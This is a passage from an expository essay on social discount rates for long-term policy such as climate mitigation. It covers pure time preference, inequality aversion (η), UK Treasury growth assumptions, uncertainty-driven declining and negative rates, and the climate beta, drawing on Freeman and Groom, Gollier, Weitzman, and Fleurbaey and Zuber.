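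Raising η also better fits the objection that poorer people would be sacrificing for richer ones, because η reduces the weight of a dollar only when the recipient is richer. A positive δ reduces that weight even if the recipient is poorer. If people in 2126 have half our income and η is 1, an extra dollar does twice as much good for them as for us, but with δ at 1.5 percent a year, the government would count it the same as 45 cents given to us.

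The figure of 97.5 percent also depends heavily on the model, which assumes that capital is the only source of income and that its return never falls, however much people save. In the textbook economy that Nordhaus's DICE model resembles, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, and technical progress raises incomes even if people save no more than they do now. When η is at least 1 and that economy is growing, the long-run saving rate cannot exceed capital's share of output, even if δ is zero. In DICE that share is 30 percent, so the sacrifice is noticeable but hardly extreme. How much impartiality would require people to save therefore depends on whether returns would hold up if they saved far more than they ever have.

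The remaining reply accepts the calculation but denies that people must always bring about the best outcome. According to Freeman and Groom, Kelleher has proposed keeping δ at zero in the main appraisal and using a separate procedure to check whether a policy places too great a burden on people today. They see the appeal of the proposal but worry that institutions might not carry out the separate check reliably. In that case, a small positive δ could serve as a rough safeguard.

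Freeman and Groom illustrate a zero δ with an economy that has no growth or risk and can have a hospital now or an identical one in 140 years. A planner with a δ of zero would be indifferent, but they think any real government would choose the hospital now. With δ at 0.5 percent, the planner would be indifferent between one hospital now and two in 140 years, and they find the choice of one now obvious too. The example may show only that governments favour their own voters. Freeman and Groom call a positive δ a blunt instrument and say that such cases don't settle the question.

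### What people's preferences can show

Millner and Heal doubt that scientists could ever reach an objective consensus on parameters like δ, because these parameters express basic value judgements. Evidence can still matter, depending on the reason someone gives for a particular δ. If the reason is impartiality, finding that most people are impatient doesn't refute it, just as finding that most people favour their relatives doesn't prove that strangers matter less. If the reason is special duty, how much people care about later generations is relevant.

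Researchers have mostly measured how people discount payments rather than well-being. In experiments where people choose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, yearly discount rates can be around 30 percent. Freeman and Groom set this evidence aside because it concerns small private sums over days or months. People may also take the early payment because they are short of cash or doubt that the later one will arrive. They often want the money today rather than tomorrow but don't mind whether it comes in 30 days or 31. A government that copied this pattern would approve future projects and then cancel them when the time came.

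A δ inferred from market returns, as Nordhaus does, depends on everything else in the model. Freeman and Groom describe a 2025 study by Johannes Emmerling and colleagues that matched a safe interest rate of 1 percent, with η at 1.5, and found a δ of about 1.5 percent. With the same η and growth of 2 percent, the plain Ramsey formula gives a δ of −2 percent for that interest rate. The allowance for risk accounts for the difference, so a mistake in it would change how much people seem to care about the future.

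The isolation argument is another reason not to estimate δ from people's saving. In a model by the economist Frikk Nesje, if concern for the next generation is 10 to 20 percent stronger than one would infer from saving, the efficient discount rate is 20 to 40 percent lower than under a calibration like Nordhaus's.

Surveys that ask people to choose on behalf of society come closer to the right question, which is how much weight society should give to later well-being. Most have found rates of pure time preference of about 1 percent or less, but a 2026 study found a rate of around 4 percent. The answers depend on the wording, respondents usually have nothing at stake, and few people can think clearly about a choice that spans a century.

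Following people's preferences about their own lives can conflict with treating generations equally. Eden (2023) shows that, under standard assumptions, a society that values future generations as much as present ones must also give priority to the young over the old. Suppose everyone discounts their own later well-being at 2 percent a year, and the government respects this but gives every whole life equal weight. A 70-year-old's well-being this year then counts for only 37 percent as much as a 20-year-old's, because it comes fifty years later in life. The government could avoid this by discounting later generations at 2 percent as well, or by ignoring how people discount within their own lives. Someone who wants both a δ of zero between generations and equal concern for the old and the young has to choose the second option. Caplin and Leahy's point about older selves gives some support for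 doing so.

Uncertainty about δ favours a low value over long periods. If a planner thinks 0 and 1.5 percent are equally likely to be right and applies Weitzman's averaging method to δ, the result is equivalent to a constant δ of about 0.5 percent over one century and 0.14 percent over five. Millner shows more generally that planners who think they may later change their minds agree about the distant future, whatever they believe now. If zero is among the views they might come to hold, δ tends towards zero over very long periods. Millner and Heal find that the most promising ways of combining different ethical views all lead to very low long-run rates.

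In their 2026 review, Freeman and Groom advise the Treasury to keep δ at 0.5 percent. They grant that the most direct ethical argument favours zero and that solid evidence on social pure time preference is hard to find. They chose 0.5 percent partly because it was the median in their own survey and in an earlier survey of economists, and partly because it was the existing value. Their figure represents pure time preference alone and excludes individual mortality and extinction. At this rate, a person's well-being in 2126 counts for about 61 percent as much as the same well-being today, and in 2226 for about 37 percent.

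They also advise the Treasury to stop testing how its results would change with δ at zero, because they prefer to deal with sustainability and disasters directly. This advice is less persuasive than the choice of 0.5 percent. Recalculating a project with δ at zero takes little work and would show ministers whether their decision depends on giving people less weight for being born later.

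## How far economic growth justifies discounting

A government that sets δ at zero will still discount money if it expects people to get richer, because the wealth effect remains in the Ramsey formula. Zuber and Fleurbaey, in *Discounting and Intergenerational Ethics*, separate two ethical questions that discounting tends to mix: whether to treat all generations equally, and how much priority to give the worse off. Someone who wants both equal treatment and priority for the worse off will discount future money in a growing economy, because the present generation is worse off than later ones.

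Freeman and Groom advise the British Treasury to use an η of 1.25 and a growth rate of 1.5 percent. If consumption per person grows at that rate for a century, it multiplies by

1.015^100 = 4.43

To someone who consumes 4.43 times as much as we do, an extra pound is worth

4.43^(−1.25) = 0.156

of an extra pound to us, or about 16 percent. Even with δ at zero, a project that takes £1 from us must give the people of 2126 about £6.40 to be worthwhile. The yearly rate behind this is 1.25 × 1.5, or 1.875 percent. Adding the δ of 0.5 percent that Freeman and Groom recommend lowers the value of the future pound from 16 pence to 9, so most of the discount over the century comes from growth.

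The argument from growth applies only to benefits that matter less to people as they get richer. HM Treasury's official guidance, *Discounting* (2026), leaves the wealth effect out of the rate for health because an extra year of life should be worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. The argument also assumes that the people who benefit will share in the growth, which Fleurbaey and Zuber doubt for climate policy.

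### The same η applied to people alive today

The same comparison applies to two people living now. With η at 1.25, an extra pound counts about 2.4 times as much for someone with half another person's income, and nearly 18 times as much for someone with a tenth of it. If a politician refuses to spend £1 to give people in 2126 £5 because they will be 4.4 times richer, then by the same reasoning she should be willing to take £5 from someone today to give £1 to someone 4.4 times poorer. Critics complain that people who use a high η to discount the future seldom apply it to the global poor.

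Freeman and Groom accept this demand for consistency. The Treasury's manual already allows officials to multiply a group's benefits by a welfare weight:

weight = (group's median income / national median income)^(−η)

With η at 1.25, a flood scheme that brings £10 million of benefits to a town on 80 percent of the national median income counts as £13.2 million. In a town 25 percent above the median, the same scheme counts as £7.6 million. Until now, the Treasury has used 1.3 for these weights and 1 for discounting. An extra pound for someone twice as rich has therefore counted as 41 pence if she is alive today and 50 pence if she lives in the future. Freeman and Groom want 1.25 for both. They also report that departments discount in every appraisal but apply the weights inconsistently, so officials have routinely marked down benefits to richer people in the future and only sometimes marked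 up benefits to poorer people today.

Neither the effect of large transfers on incentives to work nor a government's special duty to its own citizens does much to justify discounting for growth without redistributing on this scale. Transfers might weaken incentives, but an η of 1.25 already implies that a government should accept waste of up to 58 percent of a small transfer from one person to another half as rich. A special duty to citizens may explain a small foreign aid budget, but it is no reason to ignore poor citizens when choosing where to build a flood wall.

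A better reply is that inequality may be worse between contemporaries than between generations. Greaves notes that people suffer from being poorer than those around them, partly through envy and partly because poverty excludes them from social life. Nobody suffers in this way from being poorer than her great-grandchildren. *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Anthoff and Emmerling, 2016) separates aversion to inequality over time from aversion to inequality between regions, so that an analyst can give them different values. But Greaves's point supports a lower η across time than within a generation. It doesn't help someone who discounts the future steeply and gives today's poor no extra weight, who would need a reason to mind inequality between generations more than inequality between contemporaries.

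### Estimating η

Economists have looked for η in the choices of taxpayers, savers, insurance customers and governments, and in what people say in surveys.

The tax method assumes that a government sets income tax so that everyone gives up the same amount of well-being. Freeman and Groom give the formula:

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

The marginal rate is the tax on the last pound earned. If someone pays 30 percent on the last pound and 21 percent overall, the estimate of η is about 1.5. If everybody paid the same share of income, the two rates would be equal and η would be 1. A more progressive tax gives a higher estimate.

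The saving method uses the Ramsey formula to infer η from how strongly consumption growth responds to interest rates. If consumption growth rises by about 0.63 of a point when the interest rate rises by one point, η is about 1.6. The insurance method infers η from how much of their wealth people insure. A higher η widens the gap between the well-being people lose from a large loss and the well-being they gain from an equal windfall, so they insure more. Other researchers compare people's incomes with their reported life satisfaction and measure how quickly the gains in satisfaction shrink as income rises.

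| Evidence | Estimate of η |
|---|---|
| British income tax | 1.5 |
| British saving | 1.6 |
| British insurance purchases | 2.2 |
| Life satisfaction in Britain | 1.3 |
| Foreign aid | Usually below 1 |
| Survey of Ontario residents | 3.3 |
| Recommendations by economists | Mean 1.35, median 1 |
| Recommendations by philosophers | Median 1.25 |

The British and expert figures come from Freeman and Groom's review. The range for aid comes from *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy* (Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek, 2024), which collected 435 estimates from 24 studies. Estimates based on a country's whole tax system or income distribution were mostly between 1 and 2, and the paper found little support for values above 3.

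Governments therefore appear to care less about inequality when the poor live abroad. An economist who reads this as a moral view could argue that the same η should apply to people in 2126, who are also strangers. At an η of 0.7 and growth of 1.5 percent, the wealth effect would be about 1 percent a year instead of 1.9, and the government would spend more on the future. But few people would defend current aid budgets as a moral standard, and Del Campo and colleagues call it a "heroic assumption" that existing policies show what is good.

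British taxes illustrate the problem. According to Greaves, Nicholas Stern estimated in 1977 that the tax system of 1973–74 implied an η of 1.97, almost twice the value he used in his climate review. The same method applied to the late 1990s gave 1.3 to 1.4. The British may have come to care less about inequality, or the drop may reflect a change in who held power. The estimates also assume that the government wants everyone to give up the same amount of well-being, when it might want everyone to give up the same proportion.

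Del Campo and colleagues still think the evidence is useful, because democratically chosen policies may reflect social preferences and because consistency between tax and climate policy has some value. Greaves adds that someone who proposes an η outside the usual range may be committed to criticizing the values of the people whose choices produced that range.

### How the question changes the answer

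People who try to choose η by reflection usually start with the economist Arthur Okun's "leaky bucket" thought experiment. They imagine a government taking money from a richer person to give to a poorer one, losing some on the way, and judge how much it could lose before the transfer stopped being worthwhile.

An answer about how much loss is acceptable in a transfer is easy to misread, because the η it implies depends on how far apart the incomes are. In an example from Greaves, one person has £100,000 and another has £20,000. A transfer takes £40,000 from the richer person and gives £10,000 to the poorer, so 75 percent is lost. Someone who judges the result exactly as good as the starting point is committed to an η of about 1.2. But someone who accepts a 75 percent loss on a single pound moved between people whose incomes differ by a factor of two is committed to an η of 2. In Greaves's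 example, where incomes start much further apart, an η of 1.2 makes the first pound worth transferring even if 86 percent is lost. By the end, when one person has twice as much as the other, the acceptable loss is 56 percent.

Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, reverse the question. They imagine two people with equal incomes and ask how much one of them could fairly lose so that the other could become rich without limit. The welfare function stays level when

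u(first person's new income) + u(second person's new income) = 2 × u(starting income)

If η is above 1, the second person's well-being approaches a ceiling however rich he becomes, so the first person always keeps at least the share 2^(1/(1 − η)) of her income. If η is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and she can lose everything. The table compares this test with the leaky bucket and the discount for growth.

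| η | Acceptable loss on £1 moved to someone half as rich | Share of income always protected | Value of £1 in 2126 at 1.5 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 23p |
| 1.25 | 58% | 6% | 16p |
| 1.5 | 65% | 25% | 11p |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 5p |
| 3 | 87.5% | 71% | 1p |

Many people will find an η of 3 extreme when they read the second column but reasonable when they read the third. Fleurbaey and Zambrano think their framing pushes people's intuitions towards high values of η. An η of 1, which Stern and the Treasury both used, looks hard to defend by this test. The recommended 1.25 barely passes, since it would let a person on £32,000 fall to £2,000 so that somebody else could become immensely rich.

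Real policies don't offer unlimited fortunes, though. If the other person's income doubled to £64,000, an η of 1.25 would allow the first person's to fall to about £17,700, which is still a large sacrifice. The test matters most for policies that require large sacrifices from one generation to enrich another. For a small project, the relevant comparison is between an extra pound for one person and an extra pound for the other.

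### Whether the estimates measure one thing

Greaves distinguishes three things that η measures in the standard welfare function: aversion to risk, to inequality among people alive at the same time, and to inequality between people alive at different times. The insurance estimate measures aversion to risk and the tax estimate measures aversion to inequality today, but the discount rate depends on aversion to inequality over time.

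Greaves traces one argument for using a single number to the economist John Harsanyi. If you had to choose between societies without knowing which person you would be, an unequal society would be a gamble, so you would dislike inequality as much as you dislike risk. The British estimates are roughly consistent with this. Groom and the economist David Maddison pooled them, got 1.53, and could not reject the hypothesis that all the methods were measuring the same value.

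Surveys that ask people directly give less consistent results. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) found that 73 percent of survey participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite a survey in which students judged differences in environmental quality, such as air pollution. The average η was 2.9 when the differences were between people living at the same time. When they were between generations, it was 1.4 if quality was improving and 2.0 if it was getting worse.

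Besides thinking that money does less for the rich, respondents may object to unequal well-being itself. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) tried to isolate this objection by asking how much society should value an extra unit of well-being for people at seven levels of well-being. If the objection is common, estimates based on life satisfaction will be too low for anyone who shares it, because they measure only how much good money does.

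Freeman and Groom give most weight to social choices such as taxes, to life satisfaction and to expert judgement, and use saving and insurance only as a check. They arrive at 1.25, between the experts' median of 1 and the pooled British estimate of 1.5. They describe using one value for both discounting and welfare weights as a convention that keeps appraisal simple, and do not claim that people feel the same about inequality over time and inequality today. Given the students' 1.4, the figure seems reasonable for discounting. It is less well supported as a measure of how much Britain should favour its present poor, because people asked directly about inequality today often give much higher values.

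### Forecasting growth

The Treasury's guidance of February 2026 assumed that consumption per person would grow by 2 percent a year. Freeman and Groom trace this figure to the average for 1949 to 1999 and call it out of date. Consumption per person grew by 2.9 percent a year between 1976 and 2000 and by 0.8 percent a year between 2001 and 2025. In the last ten of those years, it grew by 0.3 percent a year.

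Freeman and Groom base their own figure of 1.5 percent mostly on forecasts. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, expects output per person to grow by 1.4 percent a year until 2030, 1.7 percent in the 2030s and 1.4 percent after that. Freeman and Groom assume that the whole economy will grow by 1.75 percent a year over the next thirty years and subtract 0.25 percentage points for population growth. This assumes that consumption will grow as fast as output, which it may not. Past growth averages 1.5 percent only if the average starts in 1988, and the forecast is nearly twice Britain's growth rate since 2001. If the past quarter-century is a better guide than the forecasts, even 1.5 percent is too high.

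An out-of-date growth figure also causes errors within an appraisal. Suppose officials expect the benefits of a railway to rise with incomes at 1.5 percent a year, but the discount rate assumes that incomes rise at 2 percent. With η at 1, this mismatch alone removes about a quarter of the value of a benefit sixty years away. Freeman and Groom found that some departments were already using growth assumptions that did not match the one in the discount rate.

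The next table keeps η at 1.25 and leaves out δ.

| Growth per year | Source of the figure | Consumption in 2126 | Wealth effect per year | Value of £1 in 2126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Old Treasury assumption | 7.2 times today's | 2.5% | 8p |
| 1.5% | Freeman and Groom | 4.4 times | 1.9% | 16p |
| 0.8% | Britain, 2001–2025 | 2.2 times | 1.0% | 37p |
| 0.3% | Britain, 2016–2025 | 1.3 times | 0.4% | 69p |
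| 0% | No growth | The same | 0% | £1 |
| −0.5% | Slow decline | 0.6 times | −0.6% | £1.87 |

If growth stops, the growth argument gives no reason to discount. If future people will be poorer than us, it becomes a reason to value their money more than ours. With a δ of 0.5 percent, the discount rate turns negative once consumption shrinks by more than 0.4 percent a year. When consumption is shrinking, a higher η lowers the rate, because a society that cares more about inequality should do more for descendants who will be worse off. Uncertainty about future growth also lowers the rate, since an extra pound is worth most in the futures where people are poorest.

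### Which disagreements are about values

Governments have to choose η partly on ethical grounds, but a forecast of g can be checked against later growth. Within the ranges that Freeman and Groom consider plausible for Britain, the two matter about equally. Raising η from 1 to 1.5 at their growth rate of 1.5 percent adds 0.75 points to the discount rate, and raising growth from 1 to 1.75 percent at their η of 1.25 adds 0.94. Compared with the Treasury's old values, theirs imply slower growth and greater aversion to inequality. These changes nearly cancel, so the wealth effect falls only from 2 percent (1 × 2) to 1.875 percent (1.25 × 1.5), and an official who looked only at the total would conclude that little had changed.

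A wider range of ethical views makes η the larger source of disagreement. At 1.5 percent growth, someone who accepts the students' average η of 2.9 would discount by 4.35 percent a year for growth alone, compared with 1.5 percent for someone who uses an η of 1.

How much η matters depends on the growth forecast, because η affects the discount rate only when multiplied by g. At the growth rate of 1976 to 2000, raising η from 1 to 2 adds 2.9 percentage points to the discount rate, but at the rate of the last ten years it adds 0.3. If Stern and Nordhaus had both expected no growth, their discount rates would have been 0.1 and 1.5 percent, differing only because of δ.

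## How risk and inequality can make the rate negative

The plain Ramsey formula treats future growth as known. Putting an average forecast into it produces too high a rate, because the average gives no extra weight to futures in which people are poor and an extra dollar does the most good.

A better rate comes from repeating the derivation of the Ramsey formula with several possible levels of future consumption. Society gives up a small amount x today and receives x·e^(rt) for certain after t years. (Economists use e^(rt) here instead of (1 + r)^t because it keeps the formulas short. For rates of a few percent the two are close.) Write u′(c) for the value of one more unit of consumption, which is c^(−η) in the standard function, and E for an average over the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. The loss today is x·u′(c₀), and the expected gain is x·e^(rt)·e^(−δt)·E[u′(c_t)].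 The two are equal when

r(t) = δ − (1/t) · ln( E[u′(c_t)] / u′(c₀) )

If only one future is possible, with consumption growing at the rate g, the discount rate reduces to δ + ηg. Otherwise the rate usually changes with the horizon t, so a government needs a different rate for each horizon.

Suppose δ is zero and η is 2. Consumption per person has a 90 percent chance of growing by 2 percent a year and a 10 percent chance of shrinking by 1 percent a year. Average growth is 1.7 percent, for which the Ramsey formula gives a rate of 3.4 percent. The table shows the result of treating the two futures separately.

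| Years from now | Value of an extra $1 if consumption grows | Value of an extra $1 if it shrinks | Expected value | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0.14 | $2.73 | $0.40 | 1.85% |
| 100 | $0.02 | $7.46 | $0.76 | 0.27% |
| 200 | less than $0.001 | $55.71 | $5.57 | −0.86% |

After a century, the future with growth contributes less than 2 cents to the expected value of 76 cents, although it is nine times as likely as the future with decline. Each year of growth multiplies the value of an extra dollar by about 0.96, and each year of decline multiplies it by about 1.02. The probabilities stay at 90 and 10 percent while the two values move further apart, so the future with decline eventually accounts for almost all of the expected value. The rate therefore tends towards about −2 percent, the Ramsey rate for an economy that is certain to shrink by 1 percent a year.

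At a rate of −0.86 percent, it is worth spending $1 now to give people in 2226 as little as 18 cents for certain. A government with a better use for the dollar should still choose that use, as it should with any low-return project. But it would be wrong to reject the 18 cents on the ground that later people will probably be richer.

### Weitzman's and Gollier's results

Weitzman's 1998 method, which Posner and Weisbach follow, produces rates that fall with time. If interest rates of 1 and 5 percent are equally likely over the next century, averaging the present values gives a rate of 1.7 percent. Gollier pointed out in 2004 that an analyst could just as well average the future values. A dollar invested today grows to $2.70 at 1 percent and to $131.50 at 5 percent, and the average of about $67 corresponds to a rate of 4.3 percent. As the horizon lengthens, the first method's rate approaches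 the lowest possible rate and the second's approaches the highest.

*The long run discount rate controversy* (Gollier and Hammitt 2014) explains the solution Weitzman and Gollier later agreed on, which is to weight future money by how much good it does the people who receive it. If η is 1 and δ is zero, people who can earn 5 percent let their consumption grow by 5 percent a year. After a century they are 131.5 times as rich, so $131.50 does them as much good as $1 does us. In the other future, people are 2.7 times as rich, so $2.70 does them as much good as $1 does us. Weighted this way, the future values also give a rate of 1.7 percent.

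Weitzman's conclusion holds, but it depends on the strong assumption that a change in the interest rate lasts forever. Gollier and Hammitt therefore advise governments not to derive a schedule of discount rates from his rule. The size of the effect is also uncertain. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) estimates how much uncertainty about discounting adds to the social cost of carbon, and finds that Weitzman's approximation considerably overstates the addition.

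Gollier's approach, published in 2002, starts from uncertainty about consumption. If yearly growth varies at random around a known average g, with a standard deviation of σ, the Ramsey formula gains a third term:

r = δ + ηg − ½ η(η + 1) σ²

Economists call the third term the prudence effect, because people who are unsure of their future income tend to save more. Growth in Western countries has had a standard deviation of about 3 percent over the past century. With η at 2, the term is 0.27 percentage points, which lowers a rate of 4 percent to 3.73 percent. This small reduction is the same whether the benefit is ten years away or two hundred.

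The effect stays small because independent good and bad years largely cancel out. After a hundred such years, a forecast of consumption would typically be wrong by about a third. If one surprise set the growth rate for the whole century, the forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of 20. Persistent surprises therefore make the discount rate fall with time. Gollier and Hammitt describe an economy whose long-run growth trend is either zero or 4 percent, with equal probability, and never changes. The discount rate falls from 3.8 percent for the near future to slightly below zero for the distant future, which is the rate if trend growth is zero.

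Weitzman took this reasoning to an extreme in 2009 with his "dismal theorem". He assumed that nobody knows how volatile growth is and gave very high volatility enough probability to make the expected value of an extra dollar infinite. Under these assumptions, society should do all it can to send a tiny certain amount to each later generation. Critics, including Nordhaus, replied that an extra dollar cannot be infinitely valuable even to a starving person, and that nobody has reason to take unlimited volatility seriously. The 90/10 example avoids both problems because consumption falls by a known amount and the value of a dollar stays finite.

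The argument assumes complete persistence, for which British data offer only weak support. Freeman and Groom found that the correlation between one year's consumption growth and the next was 0.12 from 1948 to 2024, which they could not distinguish from zero. When they simulated an economy that switches between fast growth and slight decline, with an 80 percent chance each year of staying in the same state, the rate for a safe benefit fell only slightly over a century. Rates in their British estimates fell substantially only when they interpreted the swings of the past two centuries as evidence that we don't know which lasting pattern of growth lies ahead. That interpretation is reasonable for a period in which the climate will move outside the range the data cover, but the data don't establish it.

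### Projects that pay when people are poor

All of these rates apply to a benefit that is certain to arrive. Fleurbaey and Zuber start from Weitzman's and Gollier's results and add that climate policy has higher returns in bad climate scenarios, and that its benefits may go largely to the poorest people, if they are the most vulnerable to warming. Each effect lowers the rate further. Because of these effects and uncertain growth, Fleurbaey and Zuber think the rate for climate policy may be negative.

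To include the first claim, let θ be what a project pays in a given future divided by what it pays on average. The rate for discounting the project's expected benefit is then

r(t) = δ − (1/t) · ln( E[θ · u′(c_t)] / u′(c₀) )

The only change is to weight each future by how much the project pays in it. The next table compares three projects that pay in a hundred years, using the same two futures.

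| Project | Pays if consumption grows | Pays if it shrinks | Expected benefit | Worth today | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toll road | $5 | $1 | $4.60 | $0.83 | 1.71% |
| Safe asset | $1 | $1 | $1.00 | $0.76 | 0.27% |
| Sea wall | $1 | $5 | $1.40 | $3.75 | −0.99% |

The road pays more than three times as much as the sea wall on average, but the sea wall is worth more than four times as much today. The sea wall works like house insurance, which loses money for the average buyer but is still worth having because it pays out after a fire.

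A government can reach the same figures without estimating a separate rate for each project. It can discount the project's benefit in each future at the Ramsey rate for that future, here about 4 percent with growth and −2 percent with decline, and then average the two present values, weighted by probability. *Stress discounting* (Cherbonnier, Gollier and Pommeret, 2025) proposes a procedure of this kind for official appraisals, in which officials would value every project in both a business-as-usual scenario and an unlikely catastrophic one. This would correct a fault in the ordinary practice of using a single discount rate, which gives a project no credit for insuring society and no penalty for adding to its risks. The paper applies the method to nuclear waste disposal.

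### The poorest people in the worst scenario

People within each future also differ in income, and Fleurbaey and Zuber include this in the rate. In an example from their general paper, the rich half of society consumes five times as much as the poor half. With η at 2, a dollar does 25 times as much good for a poor person as for a rich one. If a rich person pays and a poor person benefits fifty years later, in an economy that has not grown, the discount rate is −6.4 percent. If a poor person pays and a rich person benefits after fifty years of growth, the rate is 9.4 percent. The two rates differ by almost 16 points, about four times the gap between Stern and Nordhaus.

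This effect shrinks over longer periods because the ratio of 25 is fixed and the yearly rate spreads it over more years. Over two centuries it amounts to only 1.6 percentage points a year.

When consumption grows at different rates for rich and poor, the effect on the discount rate doesn't fade over time. In the 90/10 example, everybody is equal today, and everyone receives an equal share of the project's benefit. If a tenth of the people in the future with decline lose 2 percent of their consumption a year instead of 1 percent, the safe rate drops from 0.27 to −0.23 percent at a hundred years and from −0.86 to −1.81 percent at two hundred years. It eventually approaches −4 percent, the rate for that tenth alone. They make up a tenth of the population in a future with a 10 percent probability, but an extra dollar becomes so valuable to them that their share of the benefit outweighs all the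 others.

Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that this result holds in a general form for a wide range of welfare functions, although functions that depart from utilitarianism can change which future counts as the worst. Over a long enough horizon, the probabilities of the futures and the shares that people receive stop mattering, provided that everybody gets at least some fixed minimum share. If the project also pays best in the future where the poorest are worst off, the rate is the one that applies between the poorest people today and the poorest people in that future. Their earlier French article, *Pour des taux d'escompte équitables* (2012), illustrated this with RICE, Nordhaus's climate model with separate regions. The long-run rate came close to the one that would hold if only poor people paid for the policy and benefited from it.

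"Long enough" may be very long. The error in this approximation is inversely proportional to time, and Fleurbaey and Zuber calculate that in unfavourable cases the error could take more than 3,000 years to fall below one percentage point. In their example it takes a few centuries. They doubt that anyone can predict the effects of present policy so far ahead, and for most decisions the rates over the next two hundred years matter more than the limit.

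Their example also shows that inequality and risk together do not always make the rate negative. There is a 90 percent chance that consumption grows by 1.5 percent a year for the rich and 1.3 percent for the poor, and a 10 percent chance that it does not grow for either group. Everyone pays and benefits equally. The rate for a project with the same return in both futures is 2.1 percent at fifty years, 1.8 percent at a hundred and 1.1 percent at two hundred. For a project that yields benefits only if growth stops, the rate is zero at every horizon. It cannot fall below zero because neither group is poorer in the worst future than it is today.

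A negative rate requires either that some people end up poorer than their counterparts today or that richer people pay for benefits to poorer people. The second condition depends on how a government designs its policy. The rate is low if rich countries pay to cut emissions and farmers in poor countries suffer less drought, but higher if the policy raises heating prices for poor households and protects expensive coastal property.

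A further problem with relying on the gap between rich payers and poor beneficiaries is that the rich could instead help people who are poor now. In Fleurbaey and Zuber's example, a dollar does 25 times as much good for a poor person today as for a rich person, and an expected 8.6 times as much for a poor person in fifty years, because the poor will probably be less poor by then. If the rich would otherwise have given the dollar to today's poor, the project has to return $2.90 in fifty years to do as much good. If they would have spent it on themselves, 12 cents would be enough. A discount rate lowered because of this inequality can therefore show that climate policy does more good than consumption by the rich, but not that it does more good than a cash transfer to today's poor.

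### Small probabilities and long declines

The negative rates in the 90/10 example come from an unlikely future. The next table shows the rate for a safe benefit with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption changed | At 100 years | At 200 years | In the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27% | −0.86% | −2.0% |
| Chance of decline is 1 percent instead of 10 | 2.37% | 0.29% | −2.0% |
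| η is 1 instead of 2 | 0.92% | 0.13% | −1.0% |
| δ is 0.5 percent instead of zero | 0.77% | −0.36% | −1.5% |
| Consumption stagnates instead of shrinking | 2.14% | 1.15% | 0% |
| Decline lasts 50 years, then 2 percent growth | 2.90% | 3.43% | 4.0% |

If the decline is ten times less likely, the rate reaches the same long-run level, but later. It turns negative after about 114 years when the chance of decline is 10 percent, and after about 229 years when the chance is 1 percent. The delay matters for ordinary public projects and for much of climate policy, whose effects models can estimate only over the next two centuries. A 1 percent chance of decline can justify a rate well below the Ramsey rate of 4 percent, but not a negative rate for the year 2126.

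The effect of η changes direction with the horizon. At fifty years, lowering η from 2 to 1 reduces the rate from 1.85 to 1.39 percent, because the future with growth still has a large influence. At a hundred years, the same change raises the rate, because the future with decline dominates by then. With η at 1.25, as Freeman and Groom recommend, the rate would be 0.85 percent at a hundred years and only slightly negative, at −0.11 percent, at two hundred.

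The example is most sensitive to how long the decline lasts. If consumption shrinks for fifty years and then returns to normal growth, the discount rate at two hundred years is 3.4 percent instead of −0.86 percent. By then people in the bad future are nearly twelve times as rich as we are, so they have no special need of our help. If the decline lasted two centuries, they would have 13 percent of our consumption. Nothing like this has happened in Britain since 1831, when Freeman and Groom's figures begin, and average growth per person was positive in every period they list.

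History contains sudden collapses. Gollier and Hammitt cite the economist Robert Barro's argument that a growth record without disasters is a poor guide to future risks. Germany, Japan and France each lost around 60 percent of their output during the Second World War. All three recovered, and recovery weakens the case for a negative rate. In one of Freeman and Groom's simulations, consumption has a 2 percent chance each year of falling permanently by 40 percent. The safe rate is much lower at all horizons than without such disasters, but stays fairly flat over time. When they add an even chance of a rebound, the rate rises again.

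The case for a negative rate therefore depends on a disaster that is lasting and cumulative. Severe warming might be one, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. An economist who uses a negative rate for this reason should be able to explain what would keep people getting poorer for a hundred years or more, since neither war nor a financial crisis is a good model for such a long decline.

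### Whether climate policy works like insurance

The benefits of a climate policy could be largest in either the rich or the poor future, depending on which kind of uncertainty is larger. If they are largest when people are poor, as with the sea wall, the beta of cutting emissions (the climate beta) is negative and the discount rate is below the safe rate.

Several economists, including Weitzman, have argued that the beta is negative. On their account, the main unknown is climate sensitivity, or how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. High sensitivity makes people poorer and also makes each ton of avoided emissions more valuable. Climate models support the second claim. *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023) reports a strong positive correlation between climate sensitivity and the social cost of carbon in its simulations.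 Freeman and Groom also cite a 2021 study by Simon Dietz and colleagues, in which tipping points such as thawing permafrost raised the social cost of carbon by about 25 percent in the main estimate, with a one in ten chance of more than doubling it.

Nordhaus found a positive beta when he ran RICE many times with different assumptions. The futures with the most warming tended to be those in which people were richer, because fast growth brings high emissions. A richer world also has more to lose from warming. Gollier also found a positive beta in 2013. He judged that uncertainty about long-run growth is much larger than uncertainty about climate sensitivity and put the beta above 1. His discount rate for climate benefits rises from 3.5 percent for the near future to 4.5 percent for the distant future, the opposite of what Fleurbaey and Zuber propose. Gollier and Hammitt describe this estimate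 as very exploratory and controversial.

Some researchers now derive the sign of the climate beta from their simulations instead of choosing it. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) simulates many futures, each with its own growth path and Ramsey rate. Fast growth raises the rate, which discounts damage in that run more heavily, while slow growth lowers the rate and preserves more of the damage's value. The average over all runs therefore includes the climate beta. But the result depends on how the modellers connect warming to growth. A model in which damage is a small share of output can hardly produce a future where warming makes people poorer than they are today.

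The 90/10 example shows how strong that connection has to be. After a century, people are 7.2 times as rich as we are if consumption grows and have 37 percent of our consumption if it shrinks. A policy that saves 1 percent of income in both futures therefore pays nearly twenty times as many dollars in the rich one. To pay more dollars in the poor future while still saving 1 percent in the rich one, it would have to save about 20 percent of income in the poor one. This is plausible if warming causes the decline, since preventing the warming would then prevent much of the loss, but not if people are poor because of war or bad government, with ordinary climate damage on top.

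If growth varies only from year to year, the sign of the beta hardly matters. Gollier and Hammitt give the risk premium as

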